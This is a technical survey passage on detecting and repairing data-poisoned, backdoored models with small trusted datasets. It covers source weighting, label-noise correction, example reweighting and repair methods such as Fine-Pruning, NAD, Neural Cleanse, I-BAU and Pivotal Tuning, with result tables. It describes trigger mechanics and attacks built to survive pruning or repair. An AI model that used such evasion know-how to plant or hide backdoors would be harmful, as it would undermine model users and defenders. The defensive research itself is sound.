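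In 2019 Konstantinov and Lampert tested the method by classifying Amazon reviews of 957 products as positive or negative. For each product, the trusted set was 100 of its own reviews, and the other 956 products supplied 100 reviews each. Training on the trusted reviews alone gave an average error of 30.1%. Merging in the other 95,600 reviews raised the error to 31.2%, while weighting them lowered it only slightly, to 28.9%. No one had tampered with the extra reviews, but reviews of one product, such as a USB drive, are a poor guide to reviews of a very different one, such as a novel.

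In the second experiment, Konstantinov and Lampert divided 30,000 animal photographs into 60 groups of 500, kept one as the trusted set, and deliberately corrupted some of the other 59. They used six kinds of corruption, including shuffled labels, blurred images and swapped colour channels. Each model had to recognise one of 85 attributes, such as whether the animal is black, which makes 510 combinations of attribute and corruption. The table gives the number of combinations in which the weighted model was significantly better than each alternative. The geometric median method uses no trusted data. It trains one model per source and takes a kind of middle value of their parameters.

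| Corrupted sources (of 59) | Better than merging everything | Better than the trusted set alone | Better than the geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 115 | 505 | 32 |
| 20 | 267 | 497 | 110 |
| 40 | 438 | 475 | 457 |
| 55 | 479 | 325 | 502 |
| 59 | 484 | 0 | 497 |

The remaining cases in the table showed no significant difference. The comparison with the median shows that the trusted set matters most when most sources are corrupted. The median follows the majority, so it nearly always did worse than weighting in those cases, though it usually did as well when most sources were clean. When all 59 sources were bad, the weighted model was no better than one trained on the 500 trusted images alone, which is the best anyone could expect.

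These were linear classifiers, and the damage was crude. None of the corruptions was a backdoor.

### How small a problem the trusted set can reveal

In the same experiment, the weighted model lost its advantage over the merged one as the corruption became lighter. With 40 corrupted sources, Konstantinov and Lampert found that the weighted model did better in 438 of 510 cases when every image in those sources was corrupted, in 215 when half were, and in none when a fifth were. A tie can mean that the corruption did little harm, which was probably true at the lowest level, since the weighted model still beat training on the trusted set alone in 492 cases. But a low level of corruption that did do harm would also be hard to detect with a small trusted set.

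Suppose a fraction q of a source is poisoned and the rest has the same distribution as the trusted set. The loss of any predictor h on the source is then:

Lᵢ(h) = (1 − q) · L_T(h) + q · L_poison(h)

It differs from the loss on the target distribution by q · |L_poison(h) − L_T(h)|, which is at most q when losses are between 0 and 1. A source with 0.1% poison therefore has a discrepancy of at most 0.001, no matter what the attacker has done or which predictors the developer tries.

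The developer has to find this difference by measuring losses on the trusted set. If a classifier's true error rate is 10%, its measured rate on 1,000 random trusted examples will be within about 1.9 percentage points of it 95% of the time. The margin is 5.9 points for 100 examples and 0.6 points for 10,000. A margin of 0.1 points would require about 350,000 trusted examples, and a margin of 0.01 points, to match a poisoning rate of 0.01%, would require about 35 million.

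In practice the measurement is even less precise, because the discrepancy is the largest gap over all predictors, and searching for it also finds gaps that exist only by chance. Even a clean source can appear to differ by a few points. The problem is worst for large neural networks, because a network that can memorise both datasets can get every trusted example right and every source example wrong. The measured discrepancy is then 1 for any source, clean or not. Konstantinov and Lampert avoided this by using linear classifiers on 25 or 100 features.

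A larger trusted set would not fully solve the problem, because the bound covers average loss on ordinary inputs. By that measure, a source with 0.1% of its examples poisoned is almost as good as a clean one. But Carlini and Terzis's backdoor needed only 0.01%, and ordinary inputs do not contain its trigger. So although source weighting can find bad sources, it cannot find a few poisoned examples in a good one.

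### Many sources and no trusted set

*On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, a later paper by Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), covers the case where the developer has no trusted set but knows which source each example came from. There are N sources with m examples each. An attacker who knows all the data and the learning algorithm can replace all the examples in a fraction β of the sources, where β is less than half. The clean sources must all have the same distribution.

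Their method computes the discrepancy between every pair of sources. It keeps a source if its discrepancy from at least half of the others is below a threshold, then trains on the sources it keeps. Since more than half of the sources are clean, any source that passes must be close to at least one clean source, so including it cannot do much harm. The clean sources also pass, with high probability, because they differ from each other only by chance.

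If k sources are clean, the trained model's expected loss exceeds the best possible by an amount that shrinks at the rate of

1/√(km) + β/√m

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Take 100 sources of 10,000 examples each, ten of them corrupted. The first part is about 0.001, as if the developer had trained on the 900,000 clean examples alone, and the second part is also 0.001. One clean source alone would give 1/√m, or 0.01. An honest contributor therefore gains by pooling data with others even if some of them are malicious. The guarantee is weaker if the attacker can look at all the data before choosing which sources to corrupt, because the fourth root of β then takes the place of β. Konstantinov and colleagues suspect that this comes from their method of proof and not from the problem itself.

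The result depends on knowing where each example came from. An older theorem covers an attacker who can alter a fraction β of the examples in a single dataset. For some distributions, no algorithm has more than an even chance of getting the error below 2β, however large the dataset is. Konstantinov and colleagues prove something similar for a developer who merges many sources before training. If a fraction β of the sources are corrupt, an attacker can sometimes force an error above β/(8(1 − β)), which is about 1.4% when β is a tenth, and more data does not help. When the developer keeps the sources apart, the attacker has to put all the changes into a few of them, where large changes are visible.

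They also prove a lower limit on the error of every method, including those that keep the sources apart. For some distributions and attacks, the error exceeds β/(8m) with a probability of more than 5%. This limit does not depend on N, so adding sources does not make up for having few examples from each one. In the extreme case, every example comes from a different contributor, so m = 1. If a tenth of contributors are corrupt, the attacker can then sometimes force an error of more than 1.25%, even with millions of contributors.

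For web data, this is a reason to record the domain of every example, as LAION's lists of image addresses effectively do. But many domains supply only a few images, which makes m small. The theory also requires an honest majority of sources, which is hard to assume when lapsed domains are for sale. Clean web sources don't share one distribution either. Konstantinov and colleagues also leave out the amount of computation required, and a million domains would need about 500 billion pairwise comparisons.

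Even where the theory applies, the threshold for keeping a source shrinks only as 1/√m, where m is the number of examples per source. With 10,000 examples per source, one with around 1% of its examples poisoned could pass. The trusted set removes the need for an honest majority, but neither a trusted set nor an honest majority is enough to detect rare poison.

Researchers were still building on source weighting in 2026. *Domain-Adapted Diffusion Models for Conditional Independence Testing* (2026) describes the 2019 method as particularly relevant to its own. It also mentions UOWQ, a newer method that chooses both the weight of each source and how much data to take from it.

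### Estimating which labels are wrong

Weighting a source treats all its examples alike, but many sources repeat the same mistakes. If a web shop sometimes lists jumpers as cardigans, a developer who knows how often can correct for it and keep all the pictures. *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2018) describes a method for doing this called Gold Loss Correction (GLC).

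GLC estimates the usual table of label-noise probabilities, here called C, where C_ij is the chance that an untrusted example of true class i has the label j. The method has three steps:

1. Train a classifier on the untrusted data, mistakes included. For any input, it predicts the label that the source would probably give.
2. Run this classifier on all the trusted examples of class i and average its predictions. The average is row i of the table: C_ij = (1/nᵢ) · Σ p(label j | x), summed over the nᵢ trusted examples x of class i.
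3. Train a new classifier on both sets. On trusted examples, use the ordinary loss. On untrusted examples, multiply the new classifier's output by the table first, so that it predicts the label the source would have given, and compare that with the recorded label.

Suppose the first classifier's predictions, averaged over the trusted stop signs, are 70% "stop", 20% "speed limit" and 10% "warning". If the new classifier is certain that a scraped picture shows a stop sign, the correction raises the predicted probability of the label "speed limit" from 0 to 0.2. If the picture's scraped label is "speed limit", the loss is then −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. Without the correction, the loss would be infinite and would push the classifier towards the wrong answer.

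The estimate assumes that once the input is known, the true label gives no further information about the recorded one. Hendrycks and colleagues prove that this holds whenever each input has a single true label. A few trusted examples can be enough for an accurate table because each one contributes a full set of probabilities. On CIFAR-100 with 25 trusted images per class, replacing the estimated table with the true one improved the result by less than one percentage point.

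In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues corrupted between 0% and 100% of the untrusted labels and measured the area under the error curve, which is roughly the average error across those levels. In one test on CIFAR-10, they changed labels of each class to one particular wrong class and kept 5% of the data (2,500 images) as the trusted set. The average error was 6.6% with GLC, 53.3% without correction and 39.6% with training on the trusted images alone. GLC worked even when every untrusted label was wrong, because the true class can still be inferred from a consistent mistake once the pattern is known.

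A more realistic test used labels from a weak classifier that was right 40% of the time. With 500 trusted images, GLC reduced the error only from 28.3% to 26.9%. With 5,000, the error fell from 25.9% to 19.2%, though a rival method reached 17.8%. Apparently a table of class averages is less useful when label mistakes depend on the individual image. George and colleagues describe a more general version in which the table varies with the input, but estimating such a table requires further assumptions.

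Hendrycks and colleagues mention data poisoning as one cause of wrong labels, but GLC would probably not stop a backdoor. If 100 of 100,000 stop signs have a yellow square on them and an attacker labels those 100 as speed limits, the table's entry for stop signs labeled as speed limits rises by only 0.001. The new classifier can still learn that a yellow square means "speed limit".

### Learning a weight for each example

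Other methods skip the question of which labels are wrong and ask which examples help the model do well on the trusted set. Shu, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Weight-Net*, use a small weight network V like META-SIFT's, which turns an example's current loss into a weight between 0 and 1. The method, MW-Net, solves two problems, one inside the other:

minimise over Θ: the average loss of the model θ*(Θ) on the trusted set,

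where θ*(Θ) minimises the average of V(Lᵢ(θ); Θ) · Lᵢ(θ) over the untrusted data.

Here θ are the classifier's parameters, Θ are the weight network's, and Lᵢ is the loss on untrusted example i. MW-Net trains both networks in the same alternating steps as META-SIFT, except that it adjusts Θ according to how a trial step would change the loss on a batch of trusted examples.

The adjustment depends on gradients, the directions in which each example would move the classifier's parameters. An untrusted example's weight tends to rise if its gradient points in a similar direction to the trusted examples' average gradient, and to fall if it points the opposite way. When labels are wrong, V usually learns to give high-loss examples less weight. When some classes are rare, it learns to give them more, because high-loss examples are then often correctly labeled ones from a rare class.

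In 2019 Shu and colleagues compared MW-Net with GLC and with fine-tuning, which simply trains a finished model further on the trusted set. Each method had 1,000 trusted images. For random errors, they gave the stated share of images a label picked at random. For errors between similar classes, they moved the label to one of two related classes. The figures are accuracy on clean test images:

| Dataset | Labels changed | No correction | Fine-tuning | GLC | MW-Net |
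|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40%, at random | 68.1% | 80.5% | 88.3% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60%, at random | 53.1% | 78.8% | 83.5% | 84.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40%, at random | 51.1% | 52.5% | 61.3% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60%, at random | 30.9% | 38.2% | 50.8% | 58.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40%, to similar classes | 70.8% | 74.1% | 88.9% | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40%, to similar classes | 43.0% | 46.4% | 62.2% | 58.6% |

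MW-Net did better when the errors were random, and GLC did better when 40% of labels had moved to similar classes. This is plausible because GLC can estimate which classes the source confuses, while MW-Net uses only each example's loss and can at most ignore the example. On data without errors, MW-Net lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about one percentage point.

Results for these methods vary widely between papers. An earlier reweighting method, by Ren and colleagues, learns the weights directly, without a weight network. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with random label errors and 2,500 trusted images, it reduced the average error only from 31.9% to 30.5%. When Shu and colleagues tested it with 40% random errors and 1,000 trusted images, it raised accuracy from 68.1% to 86.9%. The two tests used different networks and measures, but these differences are probably not enough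 to explain such a gap, so a developer should test a method on their own data before relying on it.

### What newer work changes

MW-Net gives two examples with the same loss the same weight, even if one is a mislabelled picture of a dog and the other is a rare but correctly labelled picture. George and colleagues note that the two are hard to tell apart from the data alone. A later version, *CMW-Net* (2022), lets the weight depend on the class as well as the loss. It still needs a trusted set with correct labels and balanced classes, although Zeng and colleagues found that MW-Net itself tolerates some wrong labels in its trusted set.

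*Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhang, Holtz and colleagues, 2025) identifies a more basic weakness in how such weights change during training. In the first of three phases, examples that agree with the trusted set gain weight and those that conflict with it lose weight. In the second, the weights of mislabelled examples fall towards zero until the loss on the trusted set stops improving. In the third, the trusted examples have almost no loss left and hardly influence the weights, so the method can no longer reliably separate good examples from bad. This is more likely to matter when the trusted set is small, since a large network can fit 1,000 images quickly. The replacement method proposed in the paper did better than other reweighting methods in the paper's own tests.

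The analysis concerns wrong labels, but it suggests how a backdoor could survive. A stop sign with a yellow square and the label "speed limit" conflicts with the trusted stop signs early in training and may lose weight. If the model still learns to associate the square with that label, the example's loss falls and MW-Net gives it the same weight as other low-loss examples. The trusted set contains no squares, so its loss does not rise and MW-Net has no reason to lower the weight again.

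Other recent methods base the weight on more than the loss. *DataRater* (2025) trains a separate model to rate the training examples, using the gradient of the loss on held-out data. In a demonstration with sequences corrupted to different degrees, its ratings matched the amount of corruption more closely as training went on. It is in the same category as the quality filters that developers use for text. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) learns a weight for every example in a large collection from many sources, so that the trained model does well on a small, curated target set.

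These methods weight examples more flexibly, but the weights still depend on each example's effect on held-out or curated data. More flexible weights also make it easier to overfit a small trusted set. If 1,000 trusted examples determine millions of separate weights, some examples will gain weight only because they happen to improve results on those 1,000. MW-Net limits this risk by learning a single curve from loss to weight, and GLC limits it by estimating one table, which has only 100 entries for CIFAR-10.

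## How a poisoned model is repaired with trusted data

If rare poison gets through filtering and weighting, the trained model has a backdoor. Retraining without the poisoned examples would remove it, but the developer usually doesn't know which examples those are, and retraining on the same scrape would plant the backdoor again. People who downloaded the model may not have its training data. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) points out that repair is the only option for these users if they cannot find another model.

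Repair also takes so much less computing time than training that a developer can repair a model on suspicion alone. Lukas and Kerschbaum wrote in 2023 that training CLIP takes more than 10,000 hours on one graphics processor, while their repair method takes five. For ResNet-18, a much smaller network, they reported about 100 hours for training on ImageNet and at most one for repair.

A clean trusted set contains no triggers, so every repair method relies on an assumption about how the model's behaviour on clean images relates to its behaviour on images with the trigger. If that assumption is false, the backdoor can survive. The methods below are roughly in order of how much information they try to extract from the trusted set.

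### Fine-tuning and forgetting

The simplest repair is to continue training the model on the trusted set. Developers often add weight decay, a penalty on large weights:

minimise over θ: the average loss on the trusted set + λ · ‖θ‖²

Defenders hope that further training on the trusted set will remove the backdoor. Nothing in that set reinforces the link between a yellow square and "speed limit", so the link should fade as the weights change.

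Weight decay alone probably removes little of the backdoor. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Lukas and Kerschbaum fine-tuned models for up to 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.01. A weight that the trusted images never affected would shrink by only about 1% in that time, or about 10% with the momentum that developers commonly use. Most of the removal must come from training on clean images, which changes weights that the model also uses for triggered images.

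Fine-tuning on trusted images can fail to remove a backdoor when the images that trigger it use different parts of the network. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) explain in *Fine-Pruning* that many neurons output exactly zero unless their input is positive, so if no trusted image activates a neuron, gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged. In their experiments, fine-tuning completely removed a backdoor from a face-recognition model but reduced the success rate of a traffic-sign backdoor only from 99% to 92%.

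Some forgetting may also be accidental. Developers usually crop and shift images at random during fine-tuning, which leaves black edges. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, suggest that these edges may resemble a black-and-white trigger closely enough that the model unlearns the trigger by training on these correctly labelled images.

### Removing inactive neurons

Fine-Pruning turns this weakness of fine-tuning into a way of finding the backdoor. If the backdoor uses neurons that clean images leave inactive, the developer can look for those neurons and delete them:

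1. Run the trusted images through the model and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Delete neurons one at a time, starting with the least active.
3. Stop when accuracy on trusted images falls below a chosen limit.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on the trusted set to recover the lost accuracy.

Liu and colleagues observed three phases as they deleted neurons. They first deleted neurons that were inactive on all inputs, which changed nothing. They then deleted neurons that responded only to the trigger, and the attack success rate dropped sharply. After that, they deleted neurons that the model needed for clean images. The backdoors in their three models failed after they had deleted between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons. A developer who does not know the trigger cannot tell when the backdoor has failed, and so has to keep deleting neurons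 until accuracy drops.

An attacker who controls the training can make pruning less effective by forcing the backdoor to share neurons with normal behaviour. Liu and colleagues did this by training a clean network, deleting its inactive neurons, and training the rest on poisoned data. They then put the deleted neurons back as decoys, with their settings changed to keep them inactive. When a speech-recognition model attacked in this way was pruned, the decoys were removed first. Pruning until the attack success rate fell to 13% lowered accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the ordinary backdoor. But because the backdoor shared neurons with normal behaviour, fine-tuning could change those neurons, and pruning followed by fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate to zero.

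Someone who only contributes data cannot arrange this overlap, but it can arise by chance. Li and colleagues think it explains why Fine-Pruning did badly in their tests, where the network's last convolutional layer had few neurons. A backdoor can also depend on how strongly a neuron responds rather than whether it responds, in which case looking for inactive neurons will not find it.

### Learning from a fine-tuned copy

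Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) copies the poisoned model and fine-tunes the copy on the trusted set. The copy then serves as a fixed teacher while the original model, the student, trains on the same images. The student is trained to classify them correctly and to respond to the same parts of each image as the teacher.

To measure this, NAD computes an attention map for several layers. A layer has many channels, each of which gives a number for every position in the image. The map squares these numbers and adds them up across channels. If two channels give 3 and 1 at some position, the map has a value of 10 there. The student minimises:

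classification loss + β · Σ ‖A_T/‖A_T‖ − A_S/‖A_S‖‖

Here A_T and A_S are the teacher's and student's maps, and the sum runs over the chosen layers. Dividing each map by its own size means only the pattern of attention counts.

NAD relies on the teacher having already lost part of the backdoor, and on that loss showing in its response to clean images. Li and colleagues argue that fine-tuning weakens the trigger's effect and that copying the teacher's attention weakens it further. They also say that because the attention map combines all channels, it can correct backdoor neurons that clean images do not activate. This can be true only of neurons that are at least slightly active, because when a neuron's output is exactly zero, the gradient of its square is also zero and the map cannot change that neuron.

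If fine-tuning leaves the teacher's backdoor intact, the student may learn to keep its own. Li and colleagues found that even when the teacher was partly repaired, a student trained for too long copied what remained of the teacher's backdoor, so they recommend stopping after a few passes through the data.

A teacher trained from scratch on the trusted set would have no backdoor, but it would be a poor teacher. In the 2021 tests, such teachers reached 61–65% accuracy with 5% of CIFAR-10 (2,500 images). The accuracy of students trained with them fell from 86% to 75–79%.

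The developer must also choose β. A higher value removes more of the backdoor but lowers accuracy, so Li and colleagues suggest raising β until accuracy falls to the lowest acceptable level. In their main experiments, however, they used a different β for each attack, and a developer who doesn't know the attack can't do that.

### Reconstructing the trigger

The methods so far never look for the trigger. Neural Cleanse does, using the trusted images as a surface on which to try out patterns. It blends a pattern Δ into each image x through a mask m, which says how much of each pixel to replace:

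x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For each class t, it searches for the pattern and mask that minimise:

average loss when the correct answer is taken to be t + λ · (size of m)

The result is the smallest pattern found that makes the model label almost everything as t. Making a clean model label any sign as a speed limit should take a large change. In a backdoored model, adding the trigger is enough, so the change needed is no larger than the trigger. Wang and colleagues therefore look for a class whose pattern is much smaller than those of the other classes. The developer then repairs the model by training it on correctly labelled trusted images, some with this pattern added.

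This works only if the trigger is small and most classes have no backdoor. Alex and colleagues point out that if attackers target enough classes, small patterns become normal and none stands out. A reflection used as a trigger can also be too large to look suspicious if it covers the whole image.

For repair, the pattern must also resemble the real trigger. The search may find a few yellow pixels that work as well as the attacker's whole square, and a model trained to ignore those pixels may still respond to the square. The pattern may also have nothing to do with the backdoor. Even without a backdoor, image classifiers are vulnerable to universal adversarial perturbations, which are single patterns that make a model misclassify most images. When Lukas and Kerschbaum ran Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10, it produced a pattern that looked like an aeroplane and made the model classify images as "airplane".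 Training the model to ignore that pattern would leave the real backdoor in place.

### Unlearning the worst pattern

I-BAU, a method by Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, does not need to identify the target class. It combines the search for a pattern and the repair into one problem:

minimise over θ: the largest value, over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ C, of the average of L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

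The inner part searches for the one pattern δ that most reduces the model's accuracy when added to every trusted image. The outer part changes the model so that it still labels those images correctly. Because the search counts any mistake, not just one particular mistake, it also applies to models with several triggers and target classes. It is faster than a separate search for each class.

I-BAU repeats these two steps many times, but simply alternating between them was unstable in the 2021 experiments. One reason is that when the model changes, the most harmful pattern changes too. I-BAU therefore uses both parts of the gradient:

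∂H/∂θ + (∂δ/∂θ)ᵀ · ∂H/∂δ

H is the average loss in the formula above. The first part measures how changing the model would reduce the damage from the current pattern. The second part estimates how the pattern would change in response and how that would affect the damage. The developer could leave out the second part if the loss were convex and the search were perfect, but neither is true here.

The trigger must behave like a fixed pattern added to the image and fit within the limit C. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and C is 6. On a CIFAR-10 image, a 3 × 3 patch has a size of at most 5.2, and noise that changes every value by 8/255 has a size of 1.7, so the search covers both. A reflection that changes every value by 0.2 has a size of 11.1, which exceeds the limit. The developer can raise C, which had no noticeable effect on clean accuracy in the 2021 experiments. But a trigger that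 slightly bends the image changes each picture differently, so no single δ can reproduce it exactly.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues reported that I-BAU could work with as few as 100 clean images. A developer who uses so few has to assume that a model which resists harmful patterns on those images will also resist them on other images. The images must also be clean, because a few poisoned ones can disable I-BAU.

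### Pivotal Tuning

Lukas and Kerschbaum's own method, Pivotal Tuning, makes the poisoned model's internal responses different from those of a copy that still has the backdoor. NAD also uses a copy of the poisoned model, but it first partly cleans the copy by fine-tuning and then makes the model's responses similar to the copy's.

The developer clones the poisoned model and freezes one copy, called the pivot. The other copy starts out identical and trains on the trusted set. With θ̃ for the pivot's parameters and θ for those of the copy under repair, the loss is:

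CE(θ) + λ_S · SLOL(θ̃, θ) + λ_P · ‖θ̃ − θ‖

- CE is the ordinary classification loss on trusted images, which keeps the model accurate.
- SLOL, the "soft latent orthogonalization loss", is high when the two models represent the classes in a similar way.
- ‖θ̃ − θ‖ is the distance between the two sets of parameters, which keeps the repaired model close to the original.

SLOL works on the vectors that a network computes for images just before it classifies them. For each class, it averages the vectors of the trusted images to get a centre, called Cᵢ in the pivot and Ĉᵢ in the model under repair. It then adds two cosines for every pair of classes i and j:

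cos(Cᵢ − Cⱼ, Ĉᵢ − Ĉⱼ) + cos(Ĉᵢ, Ĉⱼ)

A cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The first cosine compares the direction from one class to the other between the two models. The second compares the two class centres within the repaired model.

Suppose each vector has only two numbers, and the pivot's centres are (3, 1) for stop signs and (1, 1) for speed limits, so the difference between them is (2, 0). The two models start out identical, so the first cosine is 1, and the second is about 0.89. If training moves the centres to (1, 1) and (1, −1), the difference becomes (0, 2). Both cosines are then 0, although the two classes are still as far apart and as easy to distinguish as before.

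Lukas and Kerschbaum describe right angles as the goal, but their printed algorithm adds the raw cosines to the loss, so opposite directions would reduce it further. The other two terms in the loss limit how far the model can move toward opposite directions.

Lukas and Kerschbaum give two reasons to expect this to break a backdoor. Earlier research found that images with a trigger form a dense cluster among a network's internal vectors. Training on the trusted set also moves the vectors of clean images, but the loss doesn't involve images with a yellow square. They therefore expect the vectors of those images to stay roughly where they were while the vectors of clean speed limit signs move away. The vector of a stop sign with a yellow square would then no longer be among those of speed limit signs.

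The other reason is that someone who poisons data can influence what a model learns, but not which parameters store it. Lukas and Kerschbaum therefore think that a clean model probably exists with parameters close to those of the poisoned one. Keeping the parameters close also preserves abilities that the trusted set is too small to teach again.

Both expectations can fail. The network processes clean and triggered images with the same weights, so the triggered images may move along with the speed limits and still be classified as speed limits. An attacker who controls the training can also pack the backdoor into a small share of the parameters. Removing it then requires larger changes to those parameters, which the closeness term penalizes. Lukas and Kerschbaum themselves built such an attack and another that only poisons data and spreads the trigger over several small patterns, and both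 survived the repair.

Pivotal Tuning also needs trusted images of every class to compute the class centres. One per cent of ImageNet gives about 13 images per class, and averaging so few may give a poor estimate of the centre of a varied class.

### Using the repaired model to find the backdoor

A repaired model also helps with the natural weaknesses that confuse Neural Cleanse. The poisoned and repaired models are very similar, so they probably share most of these weaknesses, but only the poisoned model should respond strongly to the planted trigger. Lukas and Kerschbaum use this difference in a detection method called calibrated trigger inversion:

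1. Repair a copy of the suspect model with Pivotal Tuning.
2. For each class, start with a random pattern the size of an image.
3. Add the pattern to trusted images, and adjust it so that the original model chooses that class while the repaired model still gives the correct label.
4. After a fixed number of steps, test the pattern on other images and measure how much better it works on the original model than on the repaired one.
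5. Take the largest difference over all classes as the model's anomaly score.

Suppose one pattern makes the original model classify 90% of images as "speed limit" but the repaired model only 5%. That difference of 85 percentage points strongly suggests a backdoor. A pattern that works on 90% of images in one model and 88% in the other probably exploits a natural weakness. Unlike Neural Cleanse, the method does not require the trigger to be small, so it can also find triggers that cover the whole image.

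The repair has to weaken the backdoor without changing much else. If it fails completely, the trigger works on both the original and the repaired model, and the difference between them is small. If it changes the model too much, their natural weaknesses may also differ, and a clean model can look suspicious. A partial repair may still be enough, because the score depends on the difference between the two models.

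Detecting a backdoor is easier than reconstructing its trigger. Lukas and Kerschbaum found that a reconstructed pattern could reveal a backdoor but differ too much from the real trigger to use for repair. The developer would still know to reject the model or to check its predictions of the suspicious class more carefully.

### Choosing settings without knowing the trigger

All these methods have settings such as λ, β or the number of training steps, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger cannot choose them by measuring the attack success rate. Lukas and Kerschbaum solve this by using the trusted images to plant a backdoor with a known trigger in a model. They try more than 20 combinations of settings for each repair method and keep the one that best removes this backdoor without lowering accuracy by more than two points. They then use the same settings against other attacks.

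The table shows the settings chosen in 2023 for a trusted set of 1% of the training data. Each step uses 128 images, so the number of steps determines the number of passes over the trusted set. A repair ends early if accuracy falls by more than two percentage points.

| Method | Steps on CIFAR-10 | Passes over 500 trusted images | Steps on ImageNet | Passes over 12,800 trusted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
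| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 1,000 | 256 | 5,000 | 50 |
| Fine-Pruning | 1,000 | 256 | 5,000 | 50 |
| NAD, after 1,000 steps for the teacher | 2,000 | 512 | 8,000 | 80 |
| Neural Cleanse, after the search | 1,000 | 256 | 3,000 | 30 |
| Pivotal Tuning | 2,000 | 512 | 10,000 | 100 |

A model trained on the same 500 images hundreds of times can easily memorise them, so its accuracy on those images is a poor measure of its accuracy on new ones. The experiments measured the drop on a separate test set. A developer with only 500 trusted images would have to set some aside for this test, leaving fewer for the repair.

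Searching for triggers adds to the computation required. Neural Cleanse used 100 steps per class on CIFAR-10 and 200 on ImageNet, or 1,000 steps in total for CIFAR-10's ten classes and 200,000 for ImageNet's 1,000.

A defender who plants a test backdoor to choose repair settings assumes that settings which remove one backdoor also remove others. This is plausible when both triggers are visible patches, but less so when one is a patch and the other is a slight bend in the image.

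### Repair methods in 2025 and 2026

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes repairing a poisoned language model by adding a second backdoor and then removing it. The defender trains the model to misbehave when it sees a trigger the defender has chosen, then trains it to respond properly to the same trigger. If the attacker's backdoor relies on some of the same internal mechanisms, this removal may weaken it too. The defender doesn't have to find the attacker's trigger, but needs a suitable clean response for every input used in the removal step.

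*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* searches for small changes, as Neural Cleanse does, but in the network's internal vectors instead of the pixels. For each class, it computes the smallest change that moves any clean example into that class, and treats an unusually small one as a sign of the backdoor. It then fine-tunes the model with that change applied. A trigger that is large in pixels can have a small effect on these vectors, so the method may catch triggers that Neural Cleanse misses. But it still assumes that a single class stands out, and the paper leaves models with several poisoned classes to future work.

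*Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) describes two more repair methods. TSBD first makes the model unlearn clean data and records which weights change. It uses these changes to identify weights that belong to the backdoor, resets them and fine-tunes the model. D3 moves the whole model away from its poisoned weights, subject to a constraint, to get it out of the area around them. Pivotal Tuning's closeness term does the reverse, on the assumption that there is a clean model close to the poisoned one.

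These newer methods still need trusted data. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) repairs a model by training a small add-on with 8,000 to 16,000 parameters, whereas methods that change the full model adjust 8 million to 87 million. This saves a lot of memory, but the repair uses clean data equal to 5% of the training set, the same share as in NAD's main experiments in 2021.

*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reduces the need for trusted data only when searching for a backdoor's trigger. It examines versions of CLIP adapted to a new task by prompt tuning, which adjusts the text input instead of retraining the whole model. It can search for the trigger using images unrelated to the task. To remove the backdoor, it adds the reconstructed trigger to clean images from the task and fine-tunes the model on them with their correct labels. In its tests, this brought the attack success rate below 10% and kept accuracy within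 about one point of the original. The developer still has to find a small trusted set for the task and check its labels.

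## What a small trusted set cannot repair

All the repair methods described so far use clean images. Defenders can use these images to check that a repaired model is still accurate, but however many they collect, they cannot use them to confirm that the backdoor is gone.

### Why clean examples cannot identify a backdoor

Suppose f is a clean model and g is a backdoored model that gives the same output as f on every input without the trigger. For any r trusted examples that do not contain the trigger:

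Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) = Σ L(g(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The two losses are equal whether r is 500 or 500 million, so a developer who compares the models by their loss on trusted data has no reason to prefer f.

Real backdoored models can be about as accurate on clean data as models without a backdoor. In the 2023 experiments by Lukas and Kerschbaum, a CIFAR-10 classifier had a clean accuracy of 95.3% without a backdoor and 95.2% with one that worked every time. Two other poisoned models scored 95.4%. On 500 trusted images, chance alone moves the measured accuracy by up to about 1.9 points in either direction, much more than these differences.

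A repair that removes the backdoor must therefore do so through something other than the loss on trusted examples, such as which neurons it deletes or how far it moves the weights. The trusted examples keep the model accurate during the repair, and having more of them lets the developer make larger changes before accuracy drops.

Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, varied the amount of trusted data for two repair methods. They planted a patch trigger in ten CIFAR-10 models and counted a backdoor as removed if the attack success rate fell to 5% or less. Their version of fine-pruning deletes the least active 30% of channels throughout the network and then fine-tunes what remains. (One fine-pruning run did not finish in some rows.)

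| Trusted images | Fine-pruning: backdoors removed | Fine-pruning: accuracy lost | Same method on unpoisoned models | Fine-tuning: backdoors removed | Fine-tuning: accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (1%) | 9 of 10 | 3.80 points | 3.79 points | 0 of 10 | 0.59 points |
| 2,500 (5%) | 9 of 9 | 2.27 | 2.17 | 1 of 10 | 1.16 |
| 5,000 (10%) | 9 of 9 | 1.62 | 1.72 | 1 of 10 | 1.04 |
| 10,000 (20%) | 10 of 10 | 1.04 | 1.21 | 6 of 10 | 0.69 |
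| 50,000 (100%) | 9 of 9 | −0.05 | 0.28 | 10 of 10 | −0.40 |

Fine-pruning removed nearly every backdoor with only 500 images. Using more images mainly restored accuracy, and the method lowered accuracy about as much on models that had no backdoor.

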